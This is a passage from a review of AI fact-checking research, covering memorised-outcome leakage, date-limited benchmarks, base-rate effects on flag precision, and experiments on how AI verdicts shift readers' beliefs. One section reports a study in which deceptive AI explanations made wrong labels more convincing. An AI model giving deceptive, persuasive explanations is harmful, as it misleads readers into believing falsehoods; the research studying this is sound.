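Hindsight can also come from the model's weights. When the researchers replaced names, places and dates in the AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and gave the model no evidence, it recognised only 13% of the true claims, down from 42%. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, because the model called more claims false and most of the claims were false. The researchers attribute most of the drop to memorised outcomes. That may be right, but hiding the names also removes information any fact-checker would need. Nobody could verify that an unnamed country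 had developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease. GPT-2, an older model that could not have memorised most of the outcomes, did not show the same drop, but it did worse on the original claims than labelling every claim false would have.

### Claims too new to have been checked

The cleanest test, *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses events from after the training cutoff and limits the evidence by date. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025, and people then checked them. About a third of the claims are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. The judge receives documents dated no later than three days before the event, the day of the event, or three days after it.

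The best of 22 models scored 72.4%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A model invented the claims, so there was probably no published fact-check to find, and the claims may be easier or harder to judge than real rumours.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models recognise when the evidence is insufficient, and report that capable models do. However, three days before the event, the correct answer was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims, so a judge that always gave this answer would have been right that often. High accuracy on the early evidence therefore doesn't show that a model can tell which claims it has enough evidence to judge.

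A benchmark can also define exactly what a judge could have known. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 Japanese claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts, and labelled them as of a fixed time using a fixed set of web sources. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, so average accuracy over all claims overstated their accuracy on the direct answers.

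Commercial chatbots answer questions about recent news very well when they can find the answer on the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers six chatbots over 14 days, with 2,100 questions based on recent articles. They answered 89% to 97% correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. But each question came from an article that a search could find, whereas a false rumour may circulate for days before anyone publishes a denial.

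In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. But models don't always open the pages they find. On sports questions, open models gave outdated answers 20% of the time when they relied only on the short previews in the search results, compared with one of 48 answers when they cited a page they had opened.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared human fact-checkers' verdicts on 100 posts with those of Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that people on X can ask to check a post. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study used 188 posts, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its figures as 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. In that version, Grok agreed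 with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. Since the fact-checkers often disagreed about these posts, this doesn't mean that Grok's verdicts were reliable.

Users often can't see what evidence Grok relied on. Wack and Warren examined its answers to about 30,000 requests from early 2026 and found that only 30% named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest cited no evidence.

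## How far to rely on a verdict: base rates, costs and what readers do

Most of the test sets described so far contain a far larger share of false items than an ordinary news feed does. A judge that wrongly flags a quarter of all true items will raise mostly false alarms if nearly all the items it checks are true. The effect of a verdict also depends on its readers, who may ignore a correct one or believe a wrong one.

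### Flags when most items are true

On Snopes25, ED2D, the debate system with a Wikipedia search, caught 203 of the 252 false claims (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 196 true ones (25.5%). If it had the same error rates on 10,000 items of which 5% are false, it would catch about 403 of the 500 false items and wrongly flag about 2,420 of the 9,500 true ones, so only about 14% of the items it flagged would be false.

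| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 403 | 97 | 500 |
| True items | 2,423 | 7,077 | 9,500 |

Only 403 of the 2,826 flags would be right, or 14%. On Snopes25 itself, 80% of ED2D's flags were right. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. If π is the base rate, H the share of false items that a judge catches and F the share of true items that it wrongly flags, then

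share of flags that are right = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is false by H/F. For ED2D this ratio is about 3.2, so a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to about 1:6.

The next table applies the formula to four judges, using error rates calculated from their precision and recall on Snopes25.

| Share of flags that are right | 2% false | 5% false | 20% false | 56% false (Snopes25) |
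|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED2D (77.9% accuracy) | 6% | 14% | 44% | 80% |
| RoBERTa (75.3%) | 5% | 13% | 41% | 78% |
| Debate-to-Detect (74.1%) | 5% | 12% | 40% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot (60.0%) | 3% | 7% | 26% | 65% |

At a base rate of 5%, ED2D's flags are about 1.5 percentage points more likely to be right than RoBERTa's. Raising the base rate from 5% to 20% makes ED2D's flags 30 points more likely to be right. Even the 18-point accuracy gap between ED2D and a plain GPT-4o prompt has a smaller effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes the same pattern for models that look for false citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are false, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right. The base rate doesn't change how the tools rank, but the top-ranked tool may still be too unreliable to use.

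Actual base rates vary a lot. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) puts misinformation at about 2% of posts on LinkedIn, 8% on YouTube and Instagram, 11% on X, 13% on Facebook and 20% on TikTok, giving more weight to posts that more people see. Its *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports about 25% on TikTok in October 2025. Both measurements cover only topics of public interest, which in the second were the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics (*SIMODS Report 2*, 2026). The rate across all posts is presumably much lower.

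The 14% is uncertain. ED2D's false alarm rate was measured on only 196 true claims and could easily be six percentage points higher or lower, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from 12% to 18%. The 14% may also be too low for an ordinary feed, because Snopes mostly checks claims that somebody already doubts. ED2D would probably flag routine posts, such as football scores and weather reports, less often.

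*Beyond Binary Detection* used GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash to look for misinformation in about 134,000 Reddit posts on cancer. On a test set labelled by people, each model caught 98% of the misinformation. On the whole collection, GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini 3,680, but they agreed on only 1,730. If each model also caught 98% of the misinformation there, the posts flagged by both must include at least 96% of it, so the collection contains at most about 1,800 such posts. At least about 40% of GPT-4o's flags and half of Gemini's would then be false alarms. The researchers sensibly kept only the posts that both models had flagged.

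### The cost of errors and the meaning of a probability

Whether a 14% chance is worth acting on depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a flagged item is false, B the benefit of acting on a false item and C the harm of acting on a true one. Acting pays if

pB > (1 − p)C.

At a base rate of 5%, ED2D wrongly flags six true items for every false one it catches, so the benefit of catching a false item (B) has to be more than six times the harm of flagging a true one (C). That is plausible if a flag sends the post to a person for review, but much less plausible if it gets the post deleted.

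A stricter cut-off would help if the judge produces usable scores. For half of ED2D's flags to be correct at this base rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 25.5% to about 4% without losing recall, which is unlikely.

Probabilities need adjusting too. The calibration that Pelrine and colleagues applied to GPT-4's scores holds for the mix of true and false statements in their labelled data. For a stream with a different mix, one has to shift the log-odds:

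new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π₂ / (1 − π₂)) − log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)),

where π₁ is the base rate in the labelled data and π₂ the base rate in the stream. A well-calibrated 80% chance that a Snopes25 claim is false becomes 14% in a stream where 5% of items are false. The correction assumes that false items in the stream resemble those in the test set, and true ones likewise. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate, which few users have.

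### ED2D's 200 readers

Han and colleagues also tested how ED2D's explanations affect readers. They recruited 200 native English speakers and split them into two groups of 100. One group judged claims ED2D had labelled correctly, and the other judged claims it had labelled wrongly.

In each group, 25 people saw only the claim, 25 saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate and its evidence, 25 saw the Snopes article, and 25 saw both. Each person judged ten true and ten false claims. The researchers warned everyone that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and they paid bonuses for correct answers.

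| Readers' accuracy | Claim only | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, ED2D correct | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True claims, ED2D correct | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False claims, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True claims, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

Correct verdicts made readers considerably more accurate. Han and colleagues call the effect comparable to that of expert fact-checks, but this slightly overstates it, since the Snopes articles did better by five points on false claims and almost eight on true ones.

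ED2D's wrong verdicts harmed readers about as much as its correct ones helped them. When ED2D called false claims true, readers' judgments of those claims were less accurate than chance. These readers were also more willing to share the claims than the control group was, with average ratings of 3.55 and 3.09 on a seven-point scale.

Showing readers an expert fact-check beside the wrong verdict undid the verdict's harm, but the verdict still made the fact-check less effective. On false claims, readers who saw both were right 68.0% of the time, eight points better than with no help but 13 points worse than with the Snopes article alone. On true claims, adding the wrong verdict lowered accuracy by seven points.

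Few people who ask a chatbot about a post have another check to compare with its answer. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok about. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate, but 84% of these posts had received no note at all. Only 968 displayed one when the researchers collected the data, and 55 had displayed one before the first question to Grok. Grok typically answered within a minute, while displayed notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question.

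Han and colleagues then gave some readers from the first group ten new claims without explanations. Those who had earlier seen only claims were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 75.9% for those who had read ED2D's debates. The paper reports 78.6% for those who had read Snopes, but their separate scores for true and false claims average 81.6%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. ED2D's readers may have learned something about assessing claims, but every debate they had read reached the right verdict. The researchers did not give the same test to people who had read debates that reached wrong verdicts.

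### Expected gain and break-even accuracy

Han and colleagues did not combine ED2D's error rates with its effect on readers, but a rough calculation is possible. If a share *a* of the verdicts is correct, a correct verdict raises readers' accuracy by G points and a wrong one lowers it by L points, then the expected change per claim is

aG − (1 − a)L,

and a verdict helps on average if *a* is greater than L / (G + L).

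| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a correct verdict (G) | 16.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Loss from a wrong verdict (L) | 17.6 points | 16.8 points |
| Share of verdicts that are correct (a) | 80.6% | 74.5% |
| Expected change | +10.1 points | +6.0 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 51% | 55% |

By this calculation, ED2D's verdicts help readers on both kinds of claim, and a judge would need to be right only a little more than half the time to help them. With Snopes25's mix of claims, readers' accuracy would rise from about 65% to 73%. ED2D was right 78% of the time, so these readers would have been right more often if they had always copied its verdict.

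However, ED2D adds almost nothing when readers also have a Snopes article. Compared with the article alone, a correct verdict adds two to four points and a wrong one subtracts seven to 13, so the expected change is −0.6 points on false claims and +0.8 on true ones.

The result also changes if a platform displays only warnings, as many do, and leaves the other items unlabelled. True items are then labelled only when they are wrongly flagged, so the labels can only reduce readers' accuracy on them. If unlabelled items have no effect on readers, accuracy would be expected to rise by 13.5 points on false items and fall by 4.3 points on true ones. With 5% false items, readers' average accuracy would fall by 3.4 points. Warnings would improve average accuracy only where more than about 24% of items are false, which is roughly the share on TikTok and well above that on the other platforms. However,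 believing one dangerous false claim may matter more than doubting several true ones.

These figures are rough. With 25 people per condition, each break-even accuracy has a standard error of about nine points, or more if we account for each person having judged ten claims of each kind. The gains and losses also come from different people and different claims, and the claims that ED2D got wrong may be unusual in other ways. No reader saw a realistic mixture of right and wrong verdicts, which might have taught them how far to trust ED2D. The control groups wrongly rejected almost a third of the true claims, which left a lot of room for improvement. People presumably doubt fewer of the true items in an ordinary feed, so confirming them would help less.

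### Other experiments on readers

People also followed wrong verdicts in larger experiments, but how much correct verdicts helped varied between studies. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) report the least favourable results in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by GPT-3.5. The model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it labelled only three of the true ones true. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

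The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower with GPT-3.5's fact-checks, a difference that could be due to chance, while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 points. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by almost 13 points.

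The human fact-checks worked almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, which GPT-3.5 seldom confirmed. So the result may have more to do with GPT-3.5's verdicts than with how people react to an AI. The human fact-checks also commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers tested them a year later than the others.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used a much better judge, a GPT-5.1 chatbot with live web search. In two studies with a total of 705 Americans, participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with the chatbot and rated it again. The researchers made one version of the chatbot left-leaning and another right-leaning, and each was correct about 80–91% of the time.

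| Average change in trust | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, verdict "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, verdict "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, verdict "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, verdict "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The formula used for ED2D gives a break-even accuracy of about 50% on true headlines and 24–37% on false ones. These levels are no higher than the break-even levels for ED2D's readers, and this chatbot's accuracy was well above them. But nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to the chatbot, so part of the change in ratings may come from being asked again. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference, except on true headlines that were politically distant from the reader, where a chatbot that also seemed distant raised trust less.

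Letting GPT-4 decline to judge some claims made its remaining verdicts on LIAR more accurate, but declining also affects readers. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, belief in false headlines rose by nine points when the model was unsure about them. With GPT-5.1, the verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies. It lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 in one study and raised it by 0.19 in the other. The wording may explain why the two models affected belief in false headlines differently, because GPT-3.5 often wrote that a headline was possible, which readers could take as mild support. A platform that wants its judge to abstain should probably test the wording first.

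A wrong verdict misleads readers more when it comes with reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated headlines or trivia statements before and after seeing a label from an AI. Some saw only the label, while others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3. For false headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief by 0.71 on a five-point scale, and an explanation added another 0.32. People who said they knew the subject were not better protected. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the verdict.

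The claim in the title is weaker. Deceptive explanations did change ratings more than honest ones, but many people had probably leaned towards the right answer to begin with, which left more room for a deceptive explanation to move them than for an honest one. The added effect of giving reasons is more worrying for systems like ED2D, which attach a whole debate to every wrong verdict.

Showing readers the evidence may help them resist wrong verdicts. In an experiment with 208 people, Warren, Sun and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) put two source documents next to each verdict from a small open model. For each of eight claims, participants chose to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies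 only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources. However, the experiment had no condition without documents, so it cannot show how much the documents improved people's choices.

The same experiment used claims chosen so that the model was right as often when it reported low certainty as when it reported high certainty. Participants still used more of the high-certainty verdicts (63%) than of the low-certainty ones (47%). People evidently take a stated percentage seriously, so a badly calibrated one will mislead them.

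### Replacing people, sorting items or advising readers

A difference in accuracy between two automatic judges is weak evidence of whether either could replace a fact-checker. Snopes25 defines the correct answer as the Snopes verdict, so no judge can score higher than the Snopes editors. ED2D disagreed with them on 22% of the claims. By comparison, PolitiFact and Snopes almost never contradict each other on claims that both have checked.

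A judge can be much less reliable and still be useful for sorting items for human review. At a base rate of 5%, a reviewer who picks items at random has to check 20, on average, to find a false one. A reviewer who checks only flagged items has to check about seven if ED2D flags them, about eight if RoBERTa does and about 14 if zero-shot GPT-4o does. However, nobody would then review the 97 false items that ED2D missed.

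The reviewers will probably cost far more than the model. He, Horne and Nevo paid about six cents per headline for web searches. At the token prices they list, a three-agent debate of 9,800 tokens would cost about three cents, and a single short answer would cost at most one cent. They paid their participants $12 an hour. At that rate, a reviewer who needs ten minutes per item would cost $2 per check. Checking all 2,826 of ED2D's flags would then cost about $5,700, compared with a few hundred dollars for the debates. Professional fact-checkers would cost more.

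This makes even a small gain in accuracy worth some money. Using ED2D instead of RoBERTa would save a little less than one check, or about $1.60, per false item found. But ED2D has to judge about 25 items to find one, so it saves money only if it costs at most six or seven cents more per item than RoBERTa. The saving also depends on ED2D being more accurate, which its lead of 12 claims on Snopes25 does not establish.

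Labelled data can cost more than either. At $2 per label, the 5,204 Chinese items on which Hu and colleagues trained BERT would cost about $10,400. Researchers usually avoid this cost by reusing verdicts that fact-checkers have published, but a platform with a new kind of content can't. Even the owner of a zero-shot judge needs some labels to find out how often it is wrong. Measuring a false alarm rate of 25% to within five points takes about 300 true items. If 5% of items are false, finding 250 false ones by random sampling means labelling about 5,000 items, which would also cost about $10,000.

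If the aim is to help a person decide, it may be better not to show them the AI's verdict first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining a person's judgment with an AI's. In the usual method, the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides if they disagree. The researchers simulated the alternative with existing human and AI judgments from ten datasets, including DeVerna and colleagues' headlines. It was more accurate than the usual method on all ten, by 4.5 points on average.

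The reason is that people are poor at telling good advice from bad. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they changed their minds only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. If a person alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, this gives an accuracy with advice of

hm + 0.80 h(1 − m) + 0.34 (1 − h)m.

With h = 65% and m = 78%, roughly the figures for Han and colleagues' readers and ED2D, the result is 71%, close to the 73% calculated from their experiment. Suppose instead that the reader and ED2D judge separately, and a third person decides when they disagree. If the judgments are independent and the third person is also right 65% of the time, accuracy is 78%, the same as ED2D alone. A professional who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 88%, but would have to check the 42% of items on which the reader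 and ED2D disagree. The gain over ED2D therefore comes mainly from the professional.

Models can also draft corrections and leave the decision to people. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI system that wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The system received only posts that enough users had already flagged as possibly misleading, so the base rate of misleading posts should be well above that of an ordinary feed. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a note was needed. GPT-5 mini dropped 29% of the posts because it judged that people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% for lack of evidence.

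Raters across the political spectrum found these AI notes more helpful than notes by people, by about ten percentage points among centrists. They were more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources, and they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, compared with 18% of the human ones), but the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. These ratings measure helpfulness and may not match a fact-checker's verdict.

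Raters who criticised the AI notes said 37% of the time that no note was needed, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Snopes25 hardly tests for this kind of false alarm, because its editors have already picked out claims worth checking.
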